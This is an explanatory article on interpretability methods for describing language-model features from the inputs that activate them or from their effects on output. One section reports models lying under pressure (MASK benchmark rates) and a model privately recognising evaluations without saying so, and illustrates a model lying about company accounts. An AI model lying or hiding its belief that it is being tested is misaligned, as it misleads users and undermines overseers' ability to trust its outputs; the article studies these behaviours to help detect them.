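# Explaining a model's internal features by its inputs or by its outputs

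## Features and the two questions an explanation can answer

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to use the numbers inside a neural network to work out what it is computing. Researchers break those numbers into features. A feature is one neuron, or one direction in the model's internal state, that they treat as a single unit of meaning and describe in words, such as "Arabic script" or "the Golden Gate Bridge". A large model can have millions of features, so another language model, called the explainer model, usually writes the descriptions.

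Evidence for a feature's description can come from the model's inputs or its outputs. An input-anchored explanation (also called "input-centric" or "input-based") describes the inputs that make the feature active. An output-anchored explanation (also called "output-centric" or "output-based") describes the model's output or behavior when the feature is active or when researchers amplify it. The two explanations are often similar, but they also often differ, and then it matters which one a reader is looking at, especially if the model has misread its input, relied on a misleading cue, reported something that isn't there, or lied.

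### Activations, neurons and sparse autoencoders

A language model splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers between the input words and the output words are called the model's activations (Anthropic, *Natural Language Autoencoders*, 2026). Each layer adds its result to the list instead of replacing what was there (*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2*), and researchers call this running list the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the list into a score for every token in its vocabulary and uses those scores to choose the next token.

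"Activation" also has a narrower meaning, the number that measures how strongly one feature is present at one point in the computation. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), a study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, is strongly active on the bridge and appears to be weakly active on other San Francisco landmarks.

A neuron, a single number that a layer computes, is usually a poor unit to describe because it can respond to many unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a small language model in which one neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The paper's explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. If that is right, the units of meaning are directions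 in the space of activations, which researchers must first find.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding them. It is a small separate network that learns to rewrite the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Write h for the activation vector at one layer and one token. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the two halves of the SAE compactly; with shorter symbols they are

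encoder: a = σ(E h + b)

decoder: ĥ = D a + c

The encoder matrix E and the offset b turn h into a much longer list a, the sparse code, with one number per feature. The function σ sets negative values to zero (some versions also zero out small positive ones). The decoder matrix D and the offset c then rebuild an approximation ĥ of the original vector. Training adjusts E, D, b and c to make a loss small, here in the form that *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) uses:

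loss = ‖h − ĥ‖² + β‖a‖₁

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the numbers in a, so minimizing it pushes most of them to zero, and β sets the weight of this term. Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 neurons and learned dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features from 8 billion activation samples.

For a single feature, number i, the equations reduce to

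aᵢ = σ(eᵢ · h + bᵢ), with aᵢdᵢ as its contribution to ĥ

where eᵢ is a row of E and dᵢ a column of D. Suppose eᵢ · h comes to 2.5 on some token and bᵢ is −1. The feature's activation is 1.5, and it contributes 1.5 times dᵢ to the rebuilt vector. On a token where eᵢ · h is 0.4 the sum is negative, σ returns zero, and the feature contributes nothing. So the encoder fixes when a feature fires, and the decoder fixes what it writes.

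The equations don't require eᵢ and dᵢ to point the same way. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher whose comment appears with Bricken and colleagues' paper, repeated the experiment on another one-layer model. He found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a feature's encoder and decoder weights, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 no relation. His explanation is that the encoder has to pick the feature out while avoiding interference from similar ones, while the decoder only has to approximate the feature's true direction. A researcher therefore has to check separately when a feature fires and what it writes, although the figure doesn't prove that a feature means one thing at the input and another at the output.

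### The earlier and the later part of the network

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, make the distinction exact by cutting the network at the feature's layer. The earlier part of the network turns an input x into the activations at that layer: the feature's own activation aᵢ(x), and everything else there, which can go under the name r(x). The later part turns those into the output. In slightly simplified notation,

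output = later(aᵢ(x), r(x))

An input-anchored explanation is an approximation, in words, of the function

x → aᵢ(x)

and an output-anchored explanation is an approximation of

z → later(z, r(x))

where z is whatever value a researcher chooses to give the feature. For an SAE feature, setting the value to z means adding (z − aᵢ)dᵢ to h. The encoder row thus belongs to the first function and the decoder column to the second.

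The first function maps a text to a number, and the second maps a number to a change in the model's output. There is no general reason to expect a good description of one to be a good description of the other. Oikarinen and colleagues, whose work covers only the input side, think an ideal explanation would describe both, possibly in different words. Because the second function includes r(x), a feature's effect depends on whatever else the model is processing at the time. An output-anchored explanation therefore holds for some range of contexts and may fail outside it.

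*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about competition in finance and business, and that promotes words about war. Somebody who saw only the activating sentences would call it a business feature, while somebody who saw only the promoted words would call it a war feature and might expect it to fire on reports from a battlefield. Seeing both makes it clear that the feature promotes "war" in business and social settings, as in "trade war", "bidding war" or "culture war". The blog version of the paper, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, adds a feature from Google's small model Gemma-2 2B that is active on "election", "inauguration" and "funeral" and promotes "day", "week" and "year", as in "election year".

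Pairs like these make some sense because a language model learns to predict the next token, and detecting something is useful for that largely because of what tends to follow it. Arad and colleagues found a feature that is active on the word "primary". When they amplified it very strongly, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if it were continuing from "primary". In two Gemma-2 models, they also found that features in the first half of the layers tended to match the tokens that activated them, while features in the last third tended to match the tokens they promoted. Few features did both.

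Some features respond to the same thing in the input that they promote in the output. Bricken and colleagues found a feature for Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. The feature also raised the probability of Arabic characters in the output. The SAE's training did not use these output effects, so the match was a real finding. But the model had only one layer, and the researchers picked the feature because it was easy to analyse.

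In deeper models the agreement is less consistent. Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared input-anchored and output-anchored descriptions by hand for 100 features of Gemma-2 2B, using only descriptions that had passed tests on both sides. They judged 41% of the pairs similar. In 23% the output description was a more abstract version of the input one, in another 23% the two covered different aspects that made sense together (as with the war feature), and in 13% there was no clear relation. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, report that the input and output meanings were not equivalent for 70.7% of the features they could describe reliably at both ends. Their running example is a feature that activates on words about cats and promotes "cute" and "lovely", and they propose describing such a feature as a mapping from cat contexts to affectionate words. In both studies, a single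 label leaves something out for most features. The difference between 59% of pairs not judged similar in the first study and 71% in the second probably means little, because the exact percentages depend on how researchers collect the output evidence and how strict the judge is about "the same".

### Association and intervention

An explanation can use outputs in two ways, which support quite different conclusions. In association, a researcher collects the inputs on which a feature is active, without changing the model, and labels each one by the model's output rather than the input's content. This shows which outputs occur with the feature. In intervention, the researcher changes the feature's value, runs the later part of the network and records how the output changes. The usual form of intervention is steering, which means amplifying a feature during a run.

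Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, work through the difference with refusals, where a model declines a request. Suppose someone sorts prompts by whether the model refused them and finds that the activation h predicts the result:

p(refusal | h) ≠ p(refusal)

This supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but it does not show that the layer helps to produce refusals, because an earlier layer may represent some other concept that affects both the layer and the refusals. Similarly, a model may often refuse prompts full of swearing, so a researcher who labelled a swearing-detection feature by the model's replies would see many refusals and might well call it a refusal feature. Yet amplifying that feature while the model writes a soup recipe could leave the recipe unchanged.

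The interventional version sets the activation to a chosen value h̃, written do(h := h̃), and compares

p(refusal | do(h := h̃)) with p(refusal)

A difference here shows that changing this activation changes refusals on the prompts tested. Joshi and colleagues warn that it doesn't establish that this is *the* mechanism of refusal, or that the effect will carry over to new jailbreaks (prompts written to get round refusals). An average over many prompts also doesn't show what would have happened on one particular prompt, which is a harder, counterfactual question.

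A method can examine a feature's output side without being interventional. Vocabulary projection, for example, lists the words that a feature's vector promotes but does not change the model's computation, so Gur-Arieh and colleagues class it as correlative.

In principle, nothing rules out features like the swearing detector. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) points out that a network can extract a characteristic of its input without that ever influencing the final output, and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) makes the same distinction between concepts that a model encodes and concepts that it uses. In the experiments in *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), removing features had effects in the predicted direction, but each feature contributed only a little. The features most selective for a kind of input were not the ones with the largest effects,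 so people who choose features to steer by reading their activating examples may miss the most effective ones.

Interventions also have a weakness, because their results can depend on how strongly the feature is steered. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, examined a feature in a small Qwen model whose activating texts support the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a sentence in which a model reminds the user that it is an AI. Without steering, disclaimers appeared in 87.5% of the replies to questions about the model's identity. Amplifying the feature did not produce more of them. At a moderate strength the replies sounded like a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers were gone. Only a minority of the philosophical replies were fully coherent, so damage to the model may explain part of this change. A similar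 feature in Gemma-2 2B gave a clearer result: when the researchers steered it in the negative direction, a collective "we" replaced the disclaimer. The original label accurately described when the feature is active but poorly described its effects, and an output-anchored label based on a single steering strength could easily have missed them too.

### Evidence, belief and output

A model's belief can conflict with either the evidence it receives or the output it produces. The evidence is what the input actually contains, as an informed observer would describe it. The belief is what the model internally represents as true and uses to choose its output. The word "belief" is functional here and does not imply experience. The output is what the model then says or does.

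Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, built a test of honesty on a similar separation. They treat a model's answer to a factual question as its belief if nothing pressures it to deceive and its answers to related questions agree. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France, for example, should also direct a traveller to Paris when asked the way to the capital. A model lies when it says something that differs from its belief and intends the listener to accept it, and it is inaccurate when its belief is false. Ren and colleagues compare beliefs with the truth about the world. For explaining features, it is more useful to compare them with the evidence in the input, because features respond to the input. A model that accurately summarises forged accounts has read its evidence correctly, even though the accounts are false.

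Suppose a user gives a model a company's accounts, which show a loss this year, and asks for a summary.

| Case | Evidence | Belief | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and honest | A loss | A loss | "The company made a loss" |
| Mistaken | A loss | A profit | "The company made a profit" |
| Lying | A loss | A loss | "The company made a profit" |
| Acting on an unstated belief | A loss; nothing states that the task is a test | A loss; this is a test | "The company made a loss", plus an extra warning and no mention of a test |

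In the correct and honest case, the model reads the right figure and reports it. The mistaken model confuses last year's profit with this year's result and reports it in good faith. The lying model has the right figure but writes the opposite, under pressure from the prompt to reassure investors. In the last case, the model represents the task as a test and adds a warning about the accounts that it would otherwise have left out.

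The mistaken model and the lying model receive the same evidence and give the same output. A feature that only responds to negative numbers would be active in both cases, and so would a feature that only promotes the word "profit". Telling the cases apart requires a feature that represents the belief that the company made a profit, which would be active when the model is mistaken and inactive when it lies. Such a feature would be hard to recognise from ordinary examples, because on most inputs the model is right and says what it believes. The feature would activate on accounts that show a profit, the model's replies would mention a profit, and the input-based and output-based explanations would both be "profit". Only cases where the model is mistaken or lies would show whether the feature follows the accounts, the model's belief or its reply.

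Lies of this kind are common enough to study. Ren and colleagues found that under pressure Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of their examples and Grok 2 on 63.0%. Those models are old now, but the pattern across 27 models is still informative. Accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty fell (−0.60). The researchers inferred each model's beliefs from its other answers, without examining its activations.

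A model's unstated belief that it is being tested may be true, and the input may contain cues to the test, such as the style of an exam question, without stating it. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple et al., 2026) defines unverbalized evaluation awareness as an internal state that reflects the recognition of a test without causing the model to write anything that acknowledges it. The paper cites figures from the UK AI Security Institute for two Anthropic models. When asked after an interaction, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5, but it raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. The paper notes that an answer given afterwards can't show whether the model had recognised the test while it was working. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised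 Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) examines the activations themselves, using a method that turns them into sentences, and reports cases in which Opus 4.6 believed it was being evaluated and did not say so.

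## Explaining a feature from the inputs that activate it

Researchers can describe a feature from its inputs by running a large collection of texts or images through the model, finding where the feature is active, and asking an explainer model what those places have in common. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) applied this method to GPT-2. GPT-4 wrote a short description of each of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons, then predicted the neuron's activations from the description alone. By this test, OpenAI reported, more than 1,000 descriptions accounted for most of their neurons' behavior at high activations. The vast majority scored poorly, and most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* later found high error rates even among the most confident descriptions.

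Neurons were hard to explain partly because they often mix unrelated meanings, and a single description of such a neuron becomes a vague generalisation, as *NeuronScope* (2026) points out. Most work has since moved to SAE features, but the procedure has changed much less. In the typical version, described in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers sample a few documents from across the feature's range of activations, show them to a language model, and ask for a description of 10 to 20 tokens.

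### Choosing a corpus

The corpus is the collection of texts or images that the researcher runs through the model. Many later projects copy the pipeline from *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2025). That paper used 10 million tokens from RedPajama-v2, a public training corpus. The researchers fed the text to the model 256 tokens at a time and recorded every feature's activation at every token.

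Researchers often call a feature "dead" if it never activates. In an SAE with 131,000 features for Google's Gemma 2 9B, 15% of the features never activated on this corpus. With stretches of 1,024 tokens, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never activated. On the Pile, a corpus closer to the SAE's training data, the figure was 1%, even with the short stretches. So most of the features that seemed dead can activate, but the short stretches of the first corpus contained nothing that triggered them. Output-anchored methods can describe some features without finding an input that activates them. The problem was smaller for an SAE with 16,000 features, which suggests that larger SAEs contain more features specific to particular kinds of text.

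A feature that activates on every corpus can also get a different description from each. The classic case is neuron 221 in BERT, an older Google language model. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) examined the sentences that most activated this neuron and found that they suggested one meaning on one dataset, another on 58,645 sentences from Wikipedia, and a third on 198,085 sentences from books. Someone who looked at only one dataset would have had no reason to doubt the result. The paper recommends using several datasets, and Oikarinen and colleagues repeat the advice.

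Paulo and colleagues found that the average quality of descriptions barely depends on the corpus, with a median score of 0.74 on RedPajama and 0.76 on the Pile. But two descriptions of the same feature can score equally well, each on its own corpus, and still not match.

A corpus may also be unable to distinguish between two descriptions of a feature. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) gives the example of a neuron in a vision model that may recognise planes, or only planes in the sky. If every plane in the corpus is flying, the corpus can't show which description is correct.

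One answer is to build the corpus instead of collecting it. To find the neurons in a code model that respond to a Python construct such as the "for" loop, Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, generates a set A of prompts in which "for" begins a loop, and a set B in which the same word appears in another role, for example inside a comment. The names, nesting and surrounding code vary at the rates found in real Python files. A set of ordinary code supplies the neuron's usual mean μ and spread σ, so that each activation x becomes z = (x − μ)/σ. The neuron's reading is then

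reading = (mean of z over A) − (mean of z over B)

A reading of 2 means that the neuron's response to the loop exceeds its response to the word alone by twice its usual spread. Repeating the measurement on a fresh set of prompts shows how much of the reading is noise. But the researcher has to name the concept in advance, so the method finds neurons for a known concept and doesn't show what an unfamiliar neuron is for.

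### Picking the examples

A common feature may be active on thousands of texts, but the explainer receives perhaps 20 to 40 of them. The main choice is whether to include only the texts that activate the feature most strongly or a sample from all activation levels.

Paulo and colleagues give one example where sampling from the whole range of activations worked better and one where using only the strongest did. For the first feature, the strongest activations led the explainer to describe "the concept of a buffer", something that separates or protects. Examples from the whole range also included "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy, and led to a description that covered those too. Another model then used each description to pick out the texts that activate the feature. It was right 74% of the time with the first description and 93% with the second, compared with 50% for guessing.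 For the other feature, the strongest activations led to a clear description about food and leftovers, with which the model was right 89% of the time. The wider sample led to a vague description about prepositions and articles, with which it was right only 54% of the time.

On average the wider sample did better, both in this study and in earlier work on GPT-2 by the research group EleutherAI. But Parkhamchuk and Payne, in a post on the forum LessWrong, found that more than 98% of a feature's activations were at the lower levels, and that these looked much noisier than the top ones. Weak activations still matter, at least in vision networks, where Oikarinen and Weng (2024) found that a neuron's influence on the output is spread quite evenly across all inputs. A description of only the strongest activations therefore leaves out much of what the neuron does. Oikarinen and Weng propose describing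 a neuron as a weighted sum of concepts, such as a certain amount of "dog" plus a certain amount of "pet".

Researchers have no standard method for choosing the example inputs. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) divides a feature's activations into four levels and takes five examples from each. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes a similar sample, adds as many as ten of the strongest examples, and uses separate articles for writing the descriptions and testing them. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) still uses only the strongest activations.

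Paulo and colleagues show 32 tokens per example and expect to miss features that depend on longer passages. With longer examples, they would have to show fewer or pay for a stronger explainer. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* centres its 32 tokens on the strongest activation, so the explainer also sees some of the text after it. In a model that processes text from left to right, that later text can't have caused the activation, but it shows what tends to come next, which is closer to evidence about outputs.

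Ranking images takes an extra step. A vision model cuts each image into patches and computes an activation for each one, so researchers must first combine these into a single number per image. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) takes the mean over all patches and shows the explainer the five highest-ranking images. Searching a larger collection improved the descriptions, but the gains shrank after about 15,000 images.

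### Marking where the feature is active

The prompt also has to show the explainer which part of each example activates the feature. Bills and colleagues gave GPT-4 a list of tokens, each with its activation. EleutherAI instead kept the text whole and put double angle brackets around the active words, as in "he was <<over the moon>> to find". Paulo and colleagues added the activations after the example (here 5, 6 and 9), which raised the median score by only about 0.01.

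With images, the researcher can show the whole picture, a mask that hides every inactive patch, or a heatmap that colours the active patches and leaves the rest of the picture visible. If shown only the whole picture, the explainer has to guess which part the feature responds to. Ferrando and colleagues compared masks with heatmaps on two vision models. They tested each description by generating an image from it and measuring how often that image activated the feature more than a random photograph did. For the vision part of Gemma 3, this happened 79% of the time with heatmaps and 72% with masks. For InternVL3 the two methods were almost level, at 78% and 77%. Masks were slightly better at picking out the right region of the image. With heatmaps, the explainer much more often named an animal in the foreground when the feature appeared to respond to the background. Masks remove both misleading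 and useful context, so the better choice depends on the feature.

In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) divide each image into a 4 × 4 grid, have a captioning model describe each square, and give the explainer the captions and activations but not the image. They can therefore reuse the procedure for text, but the captions lose visual detail, the grid can cut through objects, and many of the resulting descriptions use rather generic words.

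### Writing and choosing a description

Paulo and colleagues ask the explainer, Llama 3.1 70B, for a short description of what the marked text has in common, and tell it not to list alternatives. Having it reason step by step first took much longer without a significant gain. Writing the descriptions is cheap, at about $200 per million features.

Some explainers also receive output evidence. On Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, the explainer for one feature received texts that mention Welsh, Irish and Breton, along with words the feature promotes, including "Gael" and "Ireland". It labeled the feature as "detecting or generating" text on Celtic languages and cultures. That may well be right, but a label made this way is only partly input-anchored, and a reader can't tell from the label alone which evidence supports it.

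Since a single attempt may miss the pattern, many projects generate several candidate descriptions and keep the best one. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned an explainer small enough to do this for every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B, and reported quality similar to a human expert's on automated metrics. Kim and colleagues check where three explainers agree, but acknowledge that the explainers may share biases. Other projects give the explainer feedback. In 2023, OpenAI raised scores by having GPT-4 generate counterexamples and revise its description based on how the neuron responded to them. *SAEExplainer* (2026) builds feedback into the explainer's training, because explainers without it tend to hallucinate patterns and overgeneralise.

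Extra effort doesn't reliably produce better descriptions. Parkhamchuk and Payne built an agent that could form hypotheses about a feature, write texts to test them, steer the model and revise its description. It cost $0.39 to $1.70 per feature, thousands of times as much as the basic pipeline, and scored about the same. On one feature, it made 45 attempts to rephrase its description for a 2% gain in score, without investigating the feature further. Choosing the highest-scoring candidate may not give the most accurate description.

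### Descriptions that are too broad, too narrow or about the wrong side

Suppose a feature is active on the word "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". EleutherAI uses this example to separate two errors. The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad because it also covers many texts that don't activate the feature. The description "'stop' after 'don't'" is too narrow because it misses the cases with "won't". A researcher can detect the narrow description using examples that activate the feature, but detecting the broad one also requires texts that contain "stop" and leave the feature inactive. The basic pipeline doesn't give the explainer any of these texts. The OpenAI team had already noticed a "don't stop" neuron, and overly broad descriptions, in 2023.

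Kim and colleagues attribute some failures to the description and others to the feature itself. An explainer may miss a pattern in the form of the words, such as a shared ending, or in their context, such as a shared topic or tone. A new prompt might fix either problem. No rewording will help if the SAE has produced a feature with no coherent pattern or divided one concept arbitrarily between two features. In one pair that Kim and colleagues inspected, both features were active on tokens starting with "sta", and each looks sensible until it is compared with the other.

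A feature can also have an accurate-looking description and fail to activate when it should. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, define a feature's sensitivity as the probability that it activates on texts similar to its activating examples. If a feature for "harmful requests" has low sensitivity, its silence doesn't show that a request is harmless. They measure sensitivity without using a description at all:

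1. Collect 15 texts that activate the feature.
2. Ask a language model to write 10 new texts of the same kind.
3. Run the new texts through the model and its SAE.
4. Calculate the fraction that activates the feature.

Most features of the SAE they studied in detail, which has a million features for Gemma 2 2B, scored well on sensitivity. But of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 of 0.2 or less. Poor new texts could have produced the same result, so people compared the new texts that didn't activate the feature with the originals, without knowing which was which. They rated 79% of these new texts "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, close to the 83% for new texts that did activate the feature, so the low sensitivity was due to the features rather than the texts.

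One known cause of low sensitivity is absorption, in which a general feature such as "math" does not activate on algebra because a more specific "algebra" feature activates instead. Larger SAEs have more room for specific features, and their average sensitivity was lower: 0.85 to 0.87 with a million features, compared with 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000. These averages exclude rare features and many that need a long context, so they provide little information about the features that are hardest to study. Tian and colleagues also found that adding automated descriptions to the examples made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, apparently because some descriptions were too general.

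Parkhamchuk and Payne checked how often the standard pipeline goes wrong in practice. They took the first 50 features from one layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared the descriptions from Delphi, the software library that Paulo and colleagues released, with their own. They judged that 19 of the 50 failed:

| Problem | Descriptions | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Too broad or too narrow | 7 | A long list of tokens in place of the core pattern |
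| An output feature not identified as such | 7 | A feature that anticipates a next word related to applications |
| Factually wrong | 2 | "Short substrings" for tokens that end in "u" |
| Unclear or too long | 3 | 89 words on a pattern that 14 could describe |

The 38% failure rate is only a rough guide, because it comes from 50 features in one layer, judged by the reviewers' own criteria. Better examples would not have solved the problem for the seven output features. Their activating texts are similar mainly in what is likely to come next, and Delphi's explainer is not given the words a feature promotes. EleutherAI found one such feature that was active on assorted function words and punctuation marks. It promoted female pronouns, including "her", "she" and "herself", but the explainer found no pattern until it was also given the promoted words.

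### Causal Feature Explanation

The standard pipeline relies on association, and in a vision model even where a feature is active can be misleading. Self-attention lets each patch take in information from the rest of the image, so a feature may be most active on a patch unrelated to it. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) addresses this with Causal Feature Explanation (CaFE), which traces an activation back to the parts of the image that produced it.

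The researcher starts with an SAE trained on a layer of CLIP, a model that relates images to text. For a given feature and image, the researcher finds the patch where the feature is most active. An attribution method then works backwards from that activation, through the SAE's encoder and the earlier layers of CLIP, and gives each patch p of the original image a score A(p) for how much it contributed. The map of these scores is the feature's effective receptive field. The researcher describes the feature from the patches with high scores, even if the feature was most active at a different patch.

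One feature was most active on a patch of floor in the background of a picture, but a description based on that patch would have been useless. The attribution scores pointed to spilled pills elsewhere in the image, and Han and colleagues found that the feature, which they call "despair", activated only when spilled pills appeared together with a frowning face. Similarly, a "roaring face" feature activated only when the image showed eyes and a nose as well as an open mouth.

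The attribution scores are estimates, so Han and colleagues check them with an insertion test. They start with a blank image and add patches from the original, highest score first, measuring how quickly the feature's activation returns. They then repeat the test with the patches ordered by the feature's activation on them. If the attribution scores correctly identify the patches that cause the activation, it should return sooner with the first order. It did at every layer they report, even for features that were active in the right place, though the margin for those features was modest. A mostly blank image is an unusual input, but this limitation applies equally to both orders.

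To see how often an activation's location is misleading, the researchers inspected the first 100 features of each layer by hand. They counted a feature as non-local if the patches where it activated most strongly were not the patches that caused the activation. Such features were scarce before layer 9 and most common at layer 22, where they made up about 14%. The judgements were subjective and the sample was small, but the pattern fits the idea that attention spreads information further across the image with each layer. For most of the features they inspected, the location of an activation was a fair guide. CaFE also needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, so it takes more computation than looking at the active patches.

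CaFE is causal because its insertion test intervenes on the image and measures the change in the feature's own activation. In the notation used earlier, it explains the function x → aᵢ(x) but does not explain what the later part of the network does with that activation. The spilled pills would be the cause of the "despair" feature's activation whether the feature strongly affects what CLIP matches the picture with or has no effect at all. An explanation can therefore rest on causal interventions and still be input-anchored.

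## Explaining a feature from its effect on the output

Because a feature's effect on the output varies with the context, a researcher describing that effect has to choose which contexts to cover. Vocabulary projection, which takes the least computation, uses no context. The methods that take more computation amplify the feature on a few prompts, prompt the model for an explanation of the feature, or estimate the average effect of the later layers over about a thousand texts.

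### Vocabulary projection

Let v be the vector that a feature writes: the decoder column for an SAE feature, or the output weights for a neuron. Vocabulary projection, or VocabProj, treats v as if it were the model's final state and computes a score for every token in the vocabulary. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use the formula

w = W_U LayerNorm(v)

LayerNorm is the model's last normalisation step, which brings the vector to a standard size. W_U is the output (or unembedding) matrix, which has one row per token. The feature most directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores in w, and it suppresses those with the lowest. The researchers give the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens to an explainer model and ask for one sentence on what they have in common. In the prompt, they warn that the list may contain noise, such as unrelated words or programming jargon.

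The researchers also tried the encoder row instead of the decoder column, and the matrix that turns input tokens into vectors instead of W_U. The decoder column and W_U generally did best, as expected if the decoder determines what a feature writes. However, the samples were small, and the variants were ranked by how well their descriptions predicted activating inputs, which is an odd test for a method based on outputs.

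A VocabProj description can also get the direction of an effect wrong. The explainer receives both promoted and suppressed tokens, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues did not instruct it to distinguish between them. A feature labelled "war" could therefore make words about war less likely, so anyone steering with it should check the token scores first.

The main advantage of VocabProj is that it takes little compute. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that projecting every neuron in Gemma-2 2B takes 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations, less than 1% of what it takes to search even a small corpus for activating examples. But VocabProj covers only the part of v that reaches the end of the network unchanged. It leaves out anything the later layers compute from v, and more of these layers follow a feature in an early layer. VocabProj descriptions were indeed worse at predicting the effects of early features.

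### TokenChange

TokenChange includes the later layers by running them. Gur-Arieh and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Run 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each through the model and record the score, or logit, of every vocabulary token at every position.
2. Run the same prompts again with the feature clamped, meaning held at a chosen high value m.
3. Average the change in each vocabulary token's logit over all positions and prompts.
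4. Give the explainer the 20 tokens at each end of the list.

For a vocabulary token k, the third step computes

Δ(k) = mean of [logit of k with the feature at m − logit of k in the normal run]

TokenChange intervenes on the model, so a large Δ(k) shows that clamping the feature changed the output on those prompts. Its descriptions often resemble those from VocabProj. For the "election year" feature in Gemma-2 2B, the VocabProj description covers days, weeks, weekends and months. The TokenChange description covers weeks and weekends, and adds "some programming or markup elements". A reader can't tell whether the feature promotes code or whether clamping it that high disturbed the model.

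Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that TokenChange needs 9.9 × 10¹³ operations for all the neurons in Gemma-2 2B, even fewer than VocabProj. This seems too low, because TokenChange needs a new clamped run of 1,024 tokens for each neuron, and that many operations would cover only about eight runs. Their corpus search processes 3.2 million tokens (25,000 texts of 128 tokens), but it records the activations of every neuron in a single pass. By these numbers, TokenChange needs far less compute for a few hundred features, but the corpus search needs less beyond about 3,000.

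### Asking the model what a feature means

A language model can also explain its own features. Kharlapenko, neverix and colleagues (2024), in *Self-explaining SAE features*, ask a model for the meaning of the word "X" and supply the start of the definition for it to complete. At layer 2, they replace the residual stream at the position of "X" with the feature's decoder column multiplied by a chosen scale. The model then defines the vector as if it were a word. The method needs no activating examples or separate explainer model. Ferrando and colleagues have since applied the idea to vision models by steering a feature on a blank image.

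The results depend heavily on the scale. If it is too low, the model produces false definitions that contradict each other from one scale to the next. If it is too high, the definition becomes generic, for example "a word, phrase, or sequence of words used to refer to something specific". Kharlapenko and colleagues look for a good scale with two measurements. Self-similarity is the cosine similarity between the feature's vector and the residual stream at the end of the prompt, ten or so layers later, and shows whether the signal has survived. Entropy measures how uncertain the model is about the first word of its definition, and it tends to rise when the definitions become generic. Neither was reliable alone, so they combine them:

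score = α × self-similarity − (1 − α) × entropy

where α sets the balance. They then keep the definitions from the three scales with the highest scores.

They compared these definitions with Neuronpedia's input-based labels on 100 features of Gemma 2B where another model had judged that the two disagreed. By a lenient standard, only the self-explanation was right in 33 cases, only the label in 9, and both in 30. By a stricter standard, the methods did about equally well, with only the self-explanation right in 20 cases and only the label in 21. The labels were a weak baseline, since GPT-3.5 had written them from just a few examples.

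The difference between the two standards comes from features such as one that is most active on the word "compile" and weakly active on some synonyms. The label named the word, while the self-explanation gave its broader meaning. This tendency to give meanings made self-explanation useless for a feature that is active on words beginning with "Char". One definition was "a give or gift", apparently from "charity", and nobody could infer the spelling from that. Asking the model to repeat "X" instead of defining it helped somewhat.

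*SAEVerbalizer* (Meng, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains a model for the task instead of relying on its untrained ability. The researchers add the feature's vector to the activations at one layer of Gemma 3 27B and fine-tune the later layers to produce the feature's Neuronpedia label. Before training, the model's answers agreed with the labels for 1–3% of test features. After training on 48,000 features, they agreed for 52–81% of new ones, depending on the test set. The strength of the injected vector also mattered much less, and agreement hardly changed over a tenfold range as long as training and testing used the same strength.

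The labels behind those figures come from activating examples. The trained model learns to predict these labels from the vector that the feature writes, so its predictions are no longer independent evidence about the output. High agreement shows that the decoder column often carries enough information to guess the label but, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge, not that the label is correct. In some cases the trained model's prediction seems better than the label. For a feature that is most active on "forever" in all sorts of contexts, the label was "lasting, enduring, eternal states" and the trained model predicted "forever".

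Even without this training, a definition shows only what the model outputs when it has to treat the vector as a word. The feature may have a different effect in the middle of a recipe or a computer program.

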